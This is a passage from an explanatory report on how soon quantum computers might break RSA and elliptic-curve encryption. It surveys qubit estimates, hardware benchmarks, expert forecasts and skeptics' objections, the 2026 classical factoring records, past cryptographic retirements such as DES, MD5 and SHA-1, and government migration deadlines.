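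The French company Alice & Bob builds "cat qubits", superconducting circuits designed to make bit flips, one of the two main kinds of error, very rare. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, by its researchers Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026), estimates that breaking RSA-2048 would take 22,593 of these qubits a little over three days. The estimate assumes that a qubit goes about 100 years without a bit flip, far longer than anyone has measured. If a qubit went only about an hour without one, an extra layer of error correction would raise the requirement to about 45,000 qubits.

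The table shows estimates that give both a qubit count and a running time.

| Estimate | Key | Physical qubits | Time | Main hardware assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours | flat chip, four neighbors per qubit |
| Gidney, 2025 | RSA-2048 | under 1 million | about 5 days | same |
| *The Pinnacle Architecture* | RSA-2048 | under 100,000 | 1 month | ten connections per qubit |
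| *The Pinnacle Architecture* | RSA-2048 | 139,000 | 1 week | same |
| Pappalardo and colleagues | RSA-2048 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | almost no bit flips |
| Babbush and colleagues | 256-bit curve | under 500,000 | 18–23 minutes | flat chip, four neighbors per qubit |
| Pappalardo and colleagues | 256-bit curve | 29,588 | 1 hour | almost no bit flips |

Even the surface-code estimates depend on a gate error rate that large chips have yet to reach. Nasir and Ahmad (2026), in *Standard estimators cannot represent fault-tolerant workloads at measured error rates*, collected measurements from large superconducting chips and found a typical rate of four errors in 1,000, compared with the usual assumption of one. Google's Willow chip is at three. When they applied the measured range to the 2019 RSA circuit, the median requirement rose about 4.6 times, and the middle 90% of results spanned a factor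 of forty. This shows how much of the fall in the estimates depends on hardware improving. It doesn't predict the size of an attacker's machine, because an attacker would presumably wait for better qubits before building one. Several kinds of hardware reached one error in 1,000 or better for two-qubit gates in 2025, as Aaronson noted in *More on whether useful quantum computing is “imminent”*, though doing so across a large chip is harder.

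For a defender, the low estimates matter even if most of these designs fail, because an attacker needs only one that works.

### How far the machines have come

A machine's qubit count is a poor measure of what it can compute. In *Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers*, Proctor, Hart and colleagues (2026) instead measured the largest random circuit each machine could run successfully. They converted the requirements of Gidney's 2025 attack into the same unit.

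| Machine | Physical qubits | Largest successful circuit (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Google Willow | 105 | 216 |
| IBM ibm_boston | 156 | 204 |
| Quantinuum Helios | 98 | 1,504 |
| Needed for RSA-2048 | under 1 million | about 250 million |

These machines cannot close the gap without error correction, because a machine with gate error rate ε can run at most about 1/(2ε) operations. Proctor and colleagues tried a simple error-correcting code on Helios, with up to eight logical qubits. The largest circuit that succeeded had 40 operations, far fewer than the same machine managed without correction. They chose the code for its simplicity, so a better one should run larger circuits.

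In historical data, scores doubled every 1.4 years at Quantinuum and every 2.1 years at IBM. At those rates, the machines would reach the required level between 2050 and 2070. But the trend comes from qubits without error correction, and there are good reasons to expect corrected qubits to improve differently.

Gidney expects progress to come in a sudden jump. His example is a set of experiments that used a quantum chip to protect an ordinary bit. The bit's half-life was about 100 microseconds in 2014 and 300 milliseconds by 2023. A year later it was two hours, with only eight more qubits, because engineers had found a way to limit the damage from cosmic rays. The gains come in bursts because error rates fall exponentially as qubits are added, until a new source of error takes over. In December 2025 Gidney predicted that qubit quality would stop being the main barrier within five years. In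 a comment on Aaronson's blog he gave odds of more than 90% that some group would reach an error rate of one in a trillion per basic logical operation before 2030. However, protecting an ordinary bit is easier than protecting a qubit, and Gidney lists the number of qubits and their speed as separate barriers.

If he is right, factoring records will give little warning. Valsorda quotes Aaronson's comparison with the Manhattan Project, whose physicists could not have started with a small nuclear explosion. A machine reliable enough to factor even a modest number by the full method has most of what it needs to factor a large one. Pappalardo and colleagues propose a 512-bit discrete logarithm as a better milestone. Ordinary computers can already solve this problem, but a quantum computer would need every component of the RSA attack to do it. They estimate that this would take 6,656 cat qubits,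 and that breaking RSA-2048 would take only 3.4 times as many.

Company announcements are a poor guide too. In a16z crypto, Thaler describes one that claimed 48 logical qubits, each made from two physical qubits, which is enough to detect an error but not to correct it. Some roadmaps also count logical qubits that can perform only operations an ordinary computer could simulate. A machine with thousands of those would not necessarily be able to run Shor's algorithm.

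### Forecasts and their record

In 2015 Mosca, who devised the inequality in the previous section, put the chance that RSA-2048 would be broken at one in seven by 2026 and one in two by 2031. With less than a month of 2026 left, there is no public sign of a machine that can break it. That counts only slightly against him, because he gave an 86% chance of no break by now, and a sceptic who had put the risk at 1% would have given 99%. His 2031 forecast will be a better test, since his original odds now imply about a 42% chance of a break in the next five years.

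The Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research organization, surveys experts every year. In the 2025 survey, whose figures Shaw used, experts gave a 28–49% chance that a quantum computer able to break today's encryption would exist within ten years. Mosca's old odds for the next five years are therefore about the same as these experts' odds for ten. Nobody can check the survey's ten-year estimate against the outcome until 2035.

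In slides he presented in 2023, the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein gave even odds that a secret machine would break RSA-2048 by 2029 and that a public one would do so by 2032 (Bernstein, 2026). It is too early to judge either forecast. He also warned that forecasters were wrong to ignore improvements in algorithms, and he was right. Two years later, Gidney's new circuit and error-correction methods cut the requirement twentyfold with no change in the assumed hardware.

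Aaronson has avoided giving dates of his own. In *Quantum fault-tolerance milestones dropping like atoms*, he argued that useful error-corrected machines should arrive within a decade if hardware kept improving at its recent pace. Late in 2025 he called it a "live possibility" that an error-corrected machine would run Shor's algorithm before the next US presidential election. After investors seized on the remark, he explained in *Quantum Investment Bros* that factoring 15 would count. He saw no good reason to be nearly certain either that today's cryptography would be broken within three to five years or that it would survive the next five.

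Aaronson went further in April 2026, writing in *Will you heed my warnings NOW?* that some of the most reputable people in quantum hardware and error correction were telling him a code-breaking machine "ought to be possible by around 2029". He added that they might be too optimistic and that he was "not a timing guy". This testimony is secondhand, and the people he cites are unnamed and gave no odds. It is still some evidence, because he trusts their judgment on hardware above his own and has often criticized quantum companies for exaggeration.

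That same month Valsorda moved his target for finishing the transition from 2035 to 2029. Google's elliptic-curve paper and the neutral-atom paper had appeared within about a week of each other, Google's security staff had adopted 2029 as their own deadline, and specialists at a recent conference had presented shorter timelines than two years earlier. Valsorda admits that he does not understand all the physics, but he argues that if credible experts consider a machine possible by 2030, an outsider cannot claim to know that the chance is below 1%, and he considers anything higher too much to accept on behalf of his users. His evidence is less varied than it looks, since both the main paper and the deadline came from Google, but it is good enough to support the small probability his argument requires.

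Thaler had taken a very different view in December 2025, when he wrote that even ten years "remains ambitious" for such a machine. He argued that no existing platform was close to the hundreds of thousands or millions of physical qubits the attack required, and that nobody had shown more than a handful of logical qubits working through a long computation. The September 2026 benchmark supports him on the hardware, but his figures for what the attack requires are less well supported. He wrote that Shor's algorithm needs thousands of logical qubits, but Gidney's 2025 circuit already used about 1,400, and the 2026 designs lower the number of physical qubits to tens of thousands, if their assumptions hold.

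Thaler and Valsorda could both be right, because Thaler was judging what is likely and Valsorda what is safe to rule out. A machine in 2029 would require both the jump in quality that Gidney expects and an increase from about a hundred good qubits to at least 10,000. That seems unlikely in three years but is much harder to dismiss over ten, and the survey's range of 28–49% looks reasonable.

### When the estimates stop being public

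All these forecasts rely on published work. In his December 2025 post, Aaronson warned that the people who estimate in detail what it would take to break real cryptosystems will at some point stop publishing their estimates, and that they might already have done so. He compared them to nuclear physicists. Otto Frisch and Lise Meitner explained fission in *Nature* in February 1939, but when Frisch and Rudolf Peierls estimated in March 1940 how much uranium a bomb would need, they sent the result only through military channels.

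Three months later, Google published its elliptic-curve estimate but kept the circuits secret. Babbush and colleagues argued that the public needs to know the size of the threat but does not need instructions for an attack. They reasoned that people who overestimate the resources an attack requires will put off preparing for it. To support their figures, they published a zero-knowledge proof, which proves a claim without revealing the evidence behind it. It shows that they have a circuit of the stated size that adds curve points correctly on 9,000 test inputs. A fixed procedure generates those inputs from the circuit itself, so the team could not pick easy ones.

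Valsorda predicted that others would certainly work out the circuit before anyone had a machine to run it on. By June, Schrottenloher had published two circuits with about 1.5% more qubits than Google's and 6.5–10% fewer Toffoli gates. A commenter on Aaronson's blog had already questioned the secrecy, arguing that anyone able to build the machine could surely work out how to run Shor's algorithm on it. That is probably true of the basic attack, but a secret improvement that halved the number of qubits could make the attack possible sooner, on a smaller machine.

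Secrecy makes forecasting harder. If no lower estimate appeared for two years, outsiders could not tell whether researchers had run out of improvements or were keeping them private. A zero-knowledge proof helps only when a team chooses to publish one, and a government building a machine in secret would have no reason to. Bernstein's forecasts allow three years between a secret machine and a public one. The assessment of Mosca's odds for 2026 covers only publicly known machines.

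## Could such a quantum computer prove impossible to build?

It could, though the evidence increasingly suggests that one can be built. A few well-known scientists have argued, each for a different reason, that no quantum computer will ever break real encryption. Since 2024, experiments on several kinds of hardware have shown that error correction works in small codes much as theory predicted, but nobody has yet kept it working through a long computation.

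### The threshold theorem and its assumptions

The main reason to think that a large quantum computer can work is the threshold theorem, which theorists proved in the 1990s. A computation of any length can succeed if every operation's probability of failure is below a fixed threshold and the machine has enough extra qubits for error correction.

*Quantum computing 40 years later* proves a simple version for a qubit stored in the surface code. The machine repeatedly measures checks, which reveal errors without revealing the data. To corrupt the data without triggering a check, errors must form an unbroken chain from one edge of the patch to the opposite edge. The shortest such chain has length d, the code's distance. The decoder can complete a chain by wrongly guessing which errors occurred, but only if at least half of the chain's links were real errors.

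Suppose each qubit fails independently with probability ε. A given chain of ℓ links goes wrong with probability at most 2^ℓ × ε^(ℓ/2), where 2^ℓ bounds the number of ways to choose which links failed. A path on a square grid can continue in at most three directions at each step, so there are at most d × 3^ℓ chains of that length. The probability that any of them goes wrong is therefore at most the product, d × (36ε)^(ℓ/2). If ε is below 1/36, or about 2.8%, this bound shrinks as ℓ grows. No chain is shorter than d, so the chance of failure falls exponentially as the patch gets larger. The threshold is lower when the checks can also give wrong results, but the reasoning is similar.

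The factor ε^(ℓ/2) comes from multiplying the probabilities of separate errors, which is valid only if the errors are nearly independent. The mathematician Gil Kalai denies that they are. The theorem also assumes that real operations come close enough to ideal ones, which the physicist Mikhail Dyakonov doubts. Finally, it assumes that quantum mechanics describes the whole machine correctly, which the computer scientist Leonid Levin and the physicist Gerard 't Hooft doubt.

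### Error correction in the laboratory

Below the threshold, each step up in distance, from 3 to 5 to 7, should divide the error rate by about the same factor, while above it, larger codes have higher error rates. Google published the first definitive demonstration of error correction below the threshold in *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* in December 2024. Its distance-7 code used 101 superconducting qubits: 49 held the data, 48 measured the checks, and 4 helped to remove "leakage", in which a qubit slips out of its two working states. The chip measured every check once every 1.1 microseconds.

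The team compared this code with nine distance-3 codes and four distance-5 codes on parts of the same chip. Each step in distance, from 3 to 5 and from 5 to 7, divided the error rate by 2.14, reaching 0.143% per cycle at distance 7. The logical qubit lasted 291 microseconds, 2.4 times as long as the best physical qubit in it.

Other hardware has since shown the same behavior. The review *Neutral atom quantum computing* (2026) reports that a surface code made of atoms also improved by a factor of 2.14 when it reached distance 5. *Demonstration of Logical Error Suppression in a Surface Code Memory* (October 2026) found that errors fell as distance increased on an IBM processor available over the cloud.

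The strongest result came the same month from the company Quantinuum, which uses trapped ions. In *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026) tested a related code at three distances. Each run lasted 20 rounds of checks.

| Distance | Physical qubits | Runs | Failures | Error rate per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 15,840 | 178 | 5.5 in 10,000 |
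| 5 | 37 | 21,600 | 17 | 3.8 in 100,000 |
| 7 | 73 | 29,000 | 3 | about 5 in a million |

The error rate fell about twelvefold with each step, although the last figure is based on only three failures. Lavasani and colleagues also ran random sequences of gates on pairs of logical qubits, and going from distance 3 to 5 cut the error per gate about tenfold. But they used only the easier kind of gate, which is not enough for Shor's algorithm. A review of atom-based machines, *Neutral Atom Quantum Computing* (2026), says that going from protected storage to protected computation still requires substantial work.

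### Do errors strike together?

Kalai accepts quantum mechanics but believes that noise will always defeat error correction. *The Fully Depolarizing Noise Conjecture for Entangled Physical States* (Kalai, September 2026) restates his main conjecture, that whenever two physical qubits are entangled, some of the noise wipes out both at once, about as often as it does in a two-qubit gate.

Kalai's example uses three qubits. One gate links qubit 1 to qubit 2, another links qubit 2 to qubit 3, and measuring qubit 2 then leaves qubits 1 and 3 entangled although they never interacted directly. Suppose each gate wipes out its pair with probability 0.005. In the standard model, noise wipes out qubits 1 and 3 jointly only if both gates fail, which has probability 0.005², or 0.000025. Kalai expects a probability close to 0.005, about 200 times higher.

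A large code entangles many pairs, so the conjecture implies that errors sometimes hit a large part of the machine together. In a simple model of Kalai's, every pair of qubits has a probability t of an error, which is equally likely to hit one qubit, the other or both. For a large machine, the chance that at least a third of the qubits fail at once is at least t/6, however many qubits there are. If errors were independent, that chance would shrink exponentially as the machine grew.

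Scott Aaronson thinks experiments have already answered this question. He told Yuval Boger in an interview that Kalai had predicted trouble at 50 to 100 qubits. If a thousand gates are each 99.9% accurate and their errors are independent, the overall accuracy should be 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Kalai expected much worse, but Google, Quantinuum and others found the accuracy expected from independent errors. Kalai replies that this number measures how often nothing goes wrong, not how many qubits fail when something does. He is right, but error-correcting codes are a better test because they fail when many errors coincide.

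Quantinuum's distance-7 code ran for 580,000 rounds. If t were one in 1,000, roughly the error rate of today's best two-qubit gates, Kalai's model would predict about 100 rounds in which at least a third of the qubits failed together. A distance-7 code can reliably repair only three errors, so a large share of those rounds should have ruined the data, but Quantinuum recorded three failures. The comparison is rough, because Kalai doesn't specify the exact rate and the model treats all pairs alike. Still, t would have to be several times smaller than the gate error rate to fit this result, and Kalai expects the two to be comparable.

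The best evidence for Kalai's view comes from Google. As the hardware improved, errors in its surface codes fell more slowly than they would have if they were independent, and the team suspected extra correlations. Google also ran a simpler code, which protects against one type of error at a time, for 20 billion cycles. Six bursts of errors occurred, about one an hour, each affecting around 30 neighboring qubits, and their cause was unknown. These bursts limited the error rate to about one in 10 billion, while breaking RSA-2048 needs roughly one in a trillion. They are a serious engineering problem, but they were far rarer than the joint errors Kalai predicts. Google had already found a way to limit a more frequent kind of burst, caused by cosmic rays.

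In *The Argument against Quantum Computers* (2019), Kalai predicted that near-term attempts to build good error-correcting codes would fail. He still sees no conclusive evidence that anyone can run even a modest 20-qubit test unless ordinary computers help to produce the result through calibration or data selection. But he also proposes looking for synchronized errors in the check data from error-correction experiments, and he thinks nature does not allow, for example, a distance-15 surface code with the required noise behavior. Such a code needs 449 physical qubits, so researchers should be able to test his claim long before quantum computers threaten encryption.

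### Too many numbers to control

Dyakonov doubts that a quantum computer could be precise enough to work. Describing the state of 1,000 qubits takes about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ amplitudes, or 10³⁰⁰, far more than the number of protons in the universe. In *Prospects for quantum computing* (2014), he argues that no machine can set these amplitudes exactly, because they vary continuously. An engineer told to rotate 1,000 spins by 90 degrees needs to know how accurate the angle and the axis must be, and how much each rotation may disturb the other spins. Dyakonov complains that the threshold theorem gives a permitted error rate but not these tolerances. In *State of the art and prospects for quantum computing* (2012), he grants that error correction could work if the precision were high enough, but he expects the required precision to rise with the size of the computation, which "would be a farewell to quantum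 computing".

The number of amplitudes is less of a problem than it sounds, because fully describing 1,000 coin tosses also takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ probabilities, and nobody has to adjust them one by one. Dyakonov would be right about an analog machine, according to a reply on the blog of SIGARCH, a computer-architecture group. But engineers plan to build a quantum computer from modules that correct their own errors, much as ordinary digital circuits restore their signals at each stage.

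Error correction can do this because measuring the checks turns small continuous errors into all-or-nothing ones. If a qubit rotates too far by a small angle θ, its state becomes a superposition of no error, with probability cos²θ, and a phase flip, with probability sin²θ. For θ = 0.03 radians, the chance of a flip is about one in 1,000. In the simplest case, the measurement leaves the qubit either correct or fully flipped, and the decoder can deal with a flip.

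With many qubits, the amplitudes of different error patterns can reinforce one another, so it was unclear whether this protection would hold in a large surface code. Tamiya and Koashi (2026), in *Proof of a positive coherent-error threshold for topological quantum codes*, proved that it does. As long as the unwanted rotations stay below a certain angle, which does not shrink as the code grows, larger codes suppress them exponentially. Dyakonov's expectation is therefore wrong for this kind of error. The proof assumes perfect checks, so it fills in only one item on his list.

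Experiments address some of Dyakonov's other concerns. Google rotated the qubits by small extra angles and found that larger codes still did better than smaller ones until the angles reached a crossover point. Dyakonov had also worried that qubits rotate by themselves between operations, because their two states differ in energy. Quantinuum found from its check data that its software was tracking some of these rotations inaccurately. The team fixed the software, but the error-correcting code had already been correcting the resulting errors.

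Dyakonov also challenged theorists to show, on paper or a laptop, how to store one qubit for 100 or 1,000 times its natural lifetime. In Google's simulations, which are based on the measured faults of its components, errors keep falling up to distance 11. The qubit Google has built lasts 2.4 times the natural lifetime, still far from the 100 times Dyakonov asked for.

### Doubts about quantum mechanics itself

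Levin suspects that quantum theory stops being accurate before it reaches the scale of a useful machine. In an even superposition of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states, each amplitude is about 10⁻¹⁵⁰, while the most precise measurements Dyakonov cites reach 12 to 14 digits. Levin compares Shor's algorithm to an older method by Adi Shamir, which factors numbers very quickly if a computer can multiply integers of any size in one step. No real computer can do this, so the method reveals a flaw in the model of computation. Levin thinks Shor's result may reveal a similar flaw. Dyakonov also quotes Levin's warning that progress could stop, leaving a machine too complex for anyone to find out why.

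't Hooft has long worked on theories in which quantum mechanics emerges from deterministic rules at a much smaller scale. If nature works that way, a quantum computer could not outperform a large enough ordinary computer.

However, a quantum computer does not need each amplitude to be correct to 150 digits. Quantum mechanics is linear, so later error-free operations do not increase the overall distance between the actual state and the intended one. Levin's doubt matters only if quantum mechanics itself fails. In his talk *Quantum Computing*, Aaronson (2024) welcomed the chance to find out, since such a failure would open a new era in physics. Even then, a quantum computer might still work. Commenting on Roger Penrose's idea that gravity destroys superpositions, Aaronson said that error correction could plausibly treat the effect as one more source of noise. No experiment so far can rule out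 a failure that begins only at millions of operations, but there is no sign of one.

### Still only 15

In a 2025 paper, Peter Gutmann and Stephan Neuhaus mocked published quantum factoring records by reproducing them with an 8-bit home computer, an abacus and a dog. They argue that the records are stunts that use specially chosen numbers. For example, the square root of 10,403 is just under 102, and 10,403 = 102² − 1 = 101 × 103. Anyone can find the factors this way when the two primes are close together, and RSA software avoids such primes. Other demonstrations use "compiled" circuits, which their designers simplified using knowledge of the answer.

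This criticism of the records is sound, and Cloudflare concedes much of it by saying that 15 is the largest number factored "without cheating". But the criticism doesn't contradict any of the theorem's assumptions, because a machine without error correction would fail to factor large numbers whether or not error correction can eventually work.

In *Before we start on quantum*, Aaronson responds to people who ask why the quantum factoring record is still 15. He points out that the Manhattan Project didn't produce small explosions before a large one, and that by 1967 the Apollo program hadn't taken anyone even a tenth of the way to the moon. He wants critics to look at error correction, where the progress is happening.

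The comparison has weaknesses. Aaronson chose projects that succeeded, and a project that was going to fail might also have had little to show at this stage. The bomb's designers could also rely on a smaller demonstration, the controlled chain reaction that a reactor in Chicago sustained in 1942. A commenter on his post argues that rockets and bombs both depended on engineers first learning to stabilize the processes inside them. The error-correcting codes that now work below the threshold are a partial equivalent, but they mostly store data. A bomb also needs a critical mass, while an error-corrected computer could factor 15, then 21, then somewhat larger numbers, so there should be intermediate steps even if they follow one another quickly.

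Aaronson accepts part of this. He told Boger that researchers will have to repeat the old demonstrations, including factoring 15, on error-corrected qubits. Dyakonov asked for this in 2014, using the full algorithm without compiled shortcuts. Such a demonstration would be a better test than any existing record.

### How sure would you have to be?

How sure a company should be that such a quantum computer is impossible before it decides to wait depends on how much it could lose. The invented company from the earlier section on when to start would pay an extra $500,000 to move a year earlier. With $100 million at stake and a 28% chance that the machine arrives in time, a year's delay costs it $14 million on average. If the 28% assumes that such a machine is possible, waiting is better only if the chance that it is possible is below 0.5/14, or about 3.6%. The company would have to be more than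 96% sure that nobody can ever build one. With $10 million at stake, it would have to be more than 64% sure.

The skeptics' arguments do not justify 96% confidence. Kalai believes these computers are impossible, but he writes that he never regarded his conjecture as a reason for others to change their minds. Dyakonov's answer to when a useful machine will arrive is "Not in any foreseeable future", a weaker claim than "never". Given the results from 2024 to 2026, even 64% looks too high.

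Even a proof of impossibility would not protect the old cryptography from the mathematical weaknesses announced in December 2026.

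## How long does it take to replace a cryptographic standard?

In four earlier cases, the main users took between 6 and 15 years to drop a weak algorithm, counting from when they had both a credible warning and a replacement. Some systems kept using the old algorithm for another decade or more. The 6-to-15-year range is a rough guide to Y, the migration time in Mosca's inequality. A migration of that length, starting from NIST's 2024 standards, would end between 2030 and 2039. Most official deadlines fall between 2030 and 2035.

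### Four retirements

The Data Encryption Standard (DES), the cipher that AES replaced, became a US federal standard in 1977. Its keys had only 56 bits, and that year Diffie and Hellman estimated that a $20 million machine could try all of them in about a day. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a key in 56 hours. NIST approved AES in 2001, withdrew DES in 2005 and gave agencies two more years to stop using it. Microsoft did not remove DES from the login system of its newest Windows versions until September 2025.

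MD5 is a hash function from the early 1990s. In 1996 the cryptographer Hans Dobbertin found a serious flaw in its core and advised designers to move to other functions, including SHA-1, which had become a standard the year before. In 2004 Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues produced a collision, two different inputs with the same MD5 hash. A digital signature covers a file's hash, not the file itself, so an attacker can prepare a harmless file and a harmful one with the same hash, get the harmless one signed, and attach the signature to the other. Researchers did this with a web certificate in 2008, which let them issue certificates for any website. Firefox stopped accepting MD5 signatures on website certificates in 2011.

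Flame, spying malware that researchers discovered in the Middle East in 2012, also relied on a certificate forged with an MD5 collision. One of Microsoft's licensing services still signed customers' certificates with MD5. Flame's makers got a signature on a harmless certificate and moved it to one that could sign software, which let Flame spread between computers as a fake Windows update. The cryptographer Marc Stevens found that they had used a collision method nobody had published.

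SHA-1 came under suspicion in 2005, when Wang and two colleagues showed how to find a collision with far less work than its designers intended. Its successor, SHA-2, was already a standard. NIST told agencies to stop using SHA-1 for signatures by the end of 2010, then extended the deadline to 2013. The major browsers rejected SHA-1 certificates in the first half of 2017. That February, a team from Google and the Dutch research institute CWI published the first actual collision. NIST has told federal agencies to stop using SHA-1 altogether by the end of 2030.

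RSA needed only longer keys, not a new algorithm. In March 1999 the Netscape browser shipped with a 512-bit root certificate, and researchers factored a number of that size later the same year. Netscape removed the certificate in 2002. *I've factored the RSA keys of a Certificate Authority…* (McPherrin, 2026) describes breaking that key for fun on a desktop computer. In 2003, Adi Shamir and Eran Tromer designed a special-purpose machine that they thought could factor a 1024-bit key in a year for about $10 million. NIST again set a deadline of 2010 and extended it to 2013, and browsers began removing 1024-bit root certificates in 2014.

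| Algorithm | Warning | Replacement | First official deadline | Main cutoff | Years from warning to cutoff | Last trace or final date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DES | 1977 | 2001 (AES) | 2007 | 2007, US agencies | 30 (6 from AES) | 2025, Windows logins |
| MD5 | 1996 | 1995 (SHA-1) | none | 2011, Firefox | 15 | still in RADIUS, a network login protocol |
| SHA-1 | 2005 | 2002 (SHA-2) | 2010 | 2017, browsers | 12 | 2030, US agencies |
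| 1024-bit RSA | 2003 | longer keys, already available | 2010 | 2014, browsers | 11 | still in some email signing |

The later retirements were better timed. Agencies had nine years after the 1998 machine that cracked DES to stop using it, and Firefox accepted MD5 certificates for seven years after the first collision. Browsers dropped SHA-1 at about the time of its first public collision. As of December 2026, nobody has publicly factored a 1024-bit RSA key, and browsers began dropping such keys at least 12 years earlier.

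### The factoring records of 2026

That may not last much longer. Researchers who factored a 768-bit number in December 2009 estimated that a 1024-bit key would be about 1,000 times harder, according to Scientific American's *Record 232-digit number from cryptography challenge factored*. *Large-scale computations for PKC* (Thome, 2024) lists the next two records as 795 bits in 2019 and 829 bits in February 2020. The 829-bit factorization took about 2,900 core-years, equivalent to 2,900 processor cores running for a year. That record then stood for six and a half years.

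On 3 September 2026, Eric Lu of the software company Cognition factored an 862-bit number with the help of the company's AI coding agents. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and published the factors in *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026). Weis ran the computation on idle graphics processors (GPUs), according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026).

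Both used the number field sieve, the fastest known way to factor large RSA numbers on ordinary computers. A simpler, related method uses the same idea to factor 1,649. Dividing 41² by 1,649 leaves 32, and dividing 43² leaves 200. Neither remainder is a square, but their product is 6,400, or 80². Since 41 × 43 leaves 114 when divided by 1,649, the number 1,649 must divide 114² − 80², which equals 34 × 194. The greatest common divisor of 34 and 1,649 is 17, and 1,649 = 17 × 97. The first stage of the number field sieve, called sieving, collects numbers like 32 and 200 that have only small prime factors. The second stage uses linear algebra to find a combination whose product is a square.

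For the 862-bit number, Lu's sieving produced 8.3 billion distinct relations, and the linear algebra had to handle a matrix with about 656 million rows, according to kjfriedo's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, a Slovak summary of Lu's technical account. The whole computation took about 4,900 GPU-days, worth about $414,000, and finished in two weeks. AI agents helped move existing software onto GPUs and tune it, which made sieving about ten times cheaper, but the mathematics was not new.

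Weis estimates that breaking a 1024-bit key would take about 2,000 GPU-years, or roughly $62 million at Lu's prices. A cluster of 10,000 GPUs would need about ten weeks if the work divided evenly, but it probably wouldn't, because the linear algebra is hard to spread over many machines. Still, Ivezic reports Weis's view that many organizations with large GPU clusters could now break such a key. They would have to repeat most of the work for each further key, so the likely targets are keys that protect a great deal, such as a manufacturer's firmware-signing key.

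*Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in November 2026, AI agents working with cryptographers further reduced the computation needed to factor 1024-bit keys and to forge signatures without factoring the key. Schneier's *Entries Tagged "RSA"* (2026) describes an earlier demonstration of such a forgery, which took 1,380 core-years. The forgery works only on signatures that lack the usual padding, the fixed formatting that software adds before signing, so most RSA signatures are safe from it.

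None of this makes 2048-bit keys practical to break. The monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) estimates from the standard formula for the sieve's running time that a 2048-bit key is about 35 billion times harder to break than the 896-bit record. But six years without a new record had been poor evidence of what attackers could do, because the improvement came from engineering work that any well-funded group could have done in private.

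### Why old algorithms linger

Organizations often don't know where they use an algorithm. Microsoft banned MD5 from new code in 2005, seven years before Flame's makers exploited a service that still used it. Old algorithms also remain in documents that nobody checks. In December 2020 Schneier pointed out that page 921 of the Brexit agreement required 1024-bit RSA and SHA-1 for email containing DNA profiles, apparently because someone had copied an old text.

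Some hardware cannot be updated. In early 2016, after certification authorities had agreed to stop issuing SHA-1 certificates, the payment company Worldpay asked for more because around 10,000 of its card terminals could not handle anything newer. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, agreed to an exception so that shops could keep accepting cards.

Equipment between the two ends of a connection can also block a change. Many companies and schools run devices that inspect web traffic, and some of these reject messages they don't recognize. When Chrome turned on TLS 1.3 in 2017, one brand of filter dropped the connections and cut off internet access for school laptops in Maryland. Google had to turn the protocol off. Its designers eventually made its opening messages look like those of the previous version, and the final standard appeared in August 2018.

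Long-lived certificates delay the replacement of an algorithm. A root certificate may be valid for more than 20 years, and a browser cannot remove it without breaking every site that depends on it. Until 2015, a website certificate could last five years, so a site could keep using an old algorithm for years after the authorities stopped issuing certificates with it. This problem is shrinking because the maximum lifetime of a website certificate fell to 200 days in March 2026 and will fall to 47 days in 2029.

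The hardest step is turning off the old option. In the 1990s, US export rules limited foreign versions of web software to 512-bit RSA. The rules ended around 2000, but many servers kept supporting 512-bit RSA in case an old browser needed it. In 2015 researchers published an attack called FREAK, which let someone in the middle of a connection make a modern browser and such a server use a 512-bit key. About a third of secure websites with valid certificates still accepted 512-bit RSA. A server that adds ML-KEM but still accepts X25519 alone would likewise be open to anyone who could break X25519 and interfere with the connection.

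### Will the post-quantum change take as long?

The post-quantum transition is in one way harder than any of the four earlier ones, each of which replaced a single kind of component with something similar. A SHA-2 hash is only slightly longer than a SHA-1 hash, and a 2048-bit RSA key works just like a 1024-bit one. The post-quantum transition affects both key exchange and signatures in the same protocols and devices, and ML-DSA signatures are far larger than the ones they replace.

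Replacing key exchange should still take less time than the precedents suggest. The change needs no new certificates, so a browser and a server can switch as soon as both support the new method. Browsers now update themselves, and a few large companies run the servers behind much of the web. These companies have already moved a large share of web connections to post-quantum key exchange.

Replacing signatures depends on more people. Certification authorities need new signing hardware, browsers have to accept new root certificates, and both have to keep serving older devices. SHA-1 is probably the closest precedent, because retiring it also meant replacing the signatures on the web's certificates, which took 12 years from the warning. Twelve years from the 2024 standards would be 2036, later than every deadline described below.

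These four cases are a small sample, and people remember them partly because they went badly. Quicker replacements attracted less attention, so some probably took less time than any of these four. On the other hand, public demonstrations, such as the DES machine and the MD5 collisions, helped three of the four by making the danger hard to ignore. A quantum computer that factored a real key would be just as convincing, but it would come too late to protect traffic that had already been recorded.

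### What a known date did for Y2K

The year 2000 problem, or Y2K, had a fixed deadline. Many programs stored years as two digits and would read 2000 as 1900. The programmer Bob Bemer published a warning in 1971, but most organizations began repairs only in the second half of the 1990s. The US government told its agencies to finish by March 1999. By then 92% of their critical systems were ready, and nearly all the rest were ready by December.

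So the known date did little to make the work start sooner, but it did get the work finished. Y2K was also easier to fix than encryption is. An owner could set a test system's clock forward, see what failed, and usually repair it without waiting for anyone else. Encryption has to match at both ends of a connection, and broken encryption looks the same as encryption that works. A company that missed a date bug could still fix it in January 2000, but new encryption can't protect traffic that an adversary has already recorded.

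Some people later concluded that the Y2K repairs had been excessive, because countries that spent much less, such as Italy, also had few failures. If the post-quantum migration succeeds, people will probably make the same argument, and it will be harder to settle because intelligence agencies don't disclose which communications they failed to decrypt.

### Official deadlines

Governments have tried to set a deadline themselves. In 2022 a US national security memorandum set 2035 as the goal for the whole federal government. That September the NSA published a timetable for national security systems, the Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 (CNSA 2.0). NIST's draft of November 2024 has two stages, after the first of which an algorithm is "deprecated", meaning that agencies may use it only if they accept the risk, and after the second they may not use it at all. Britain's National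 Cyber Security Centre and the European Union's member states followed with roadmaps in 2025.

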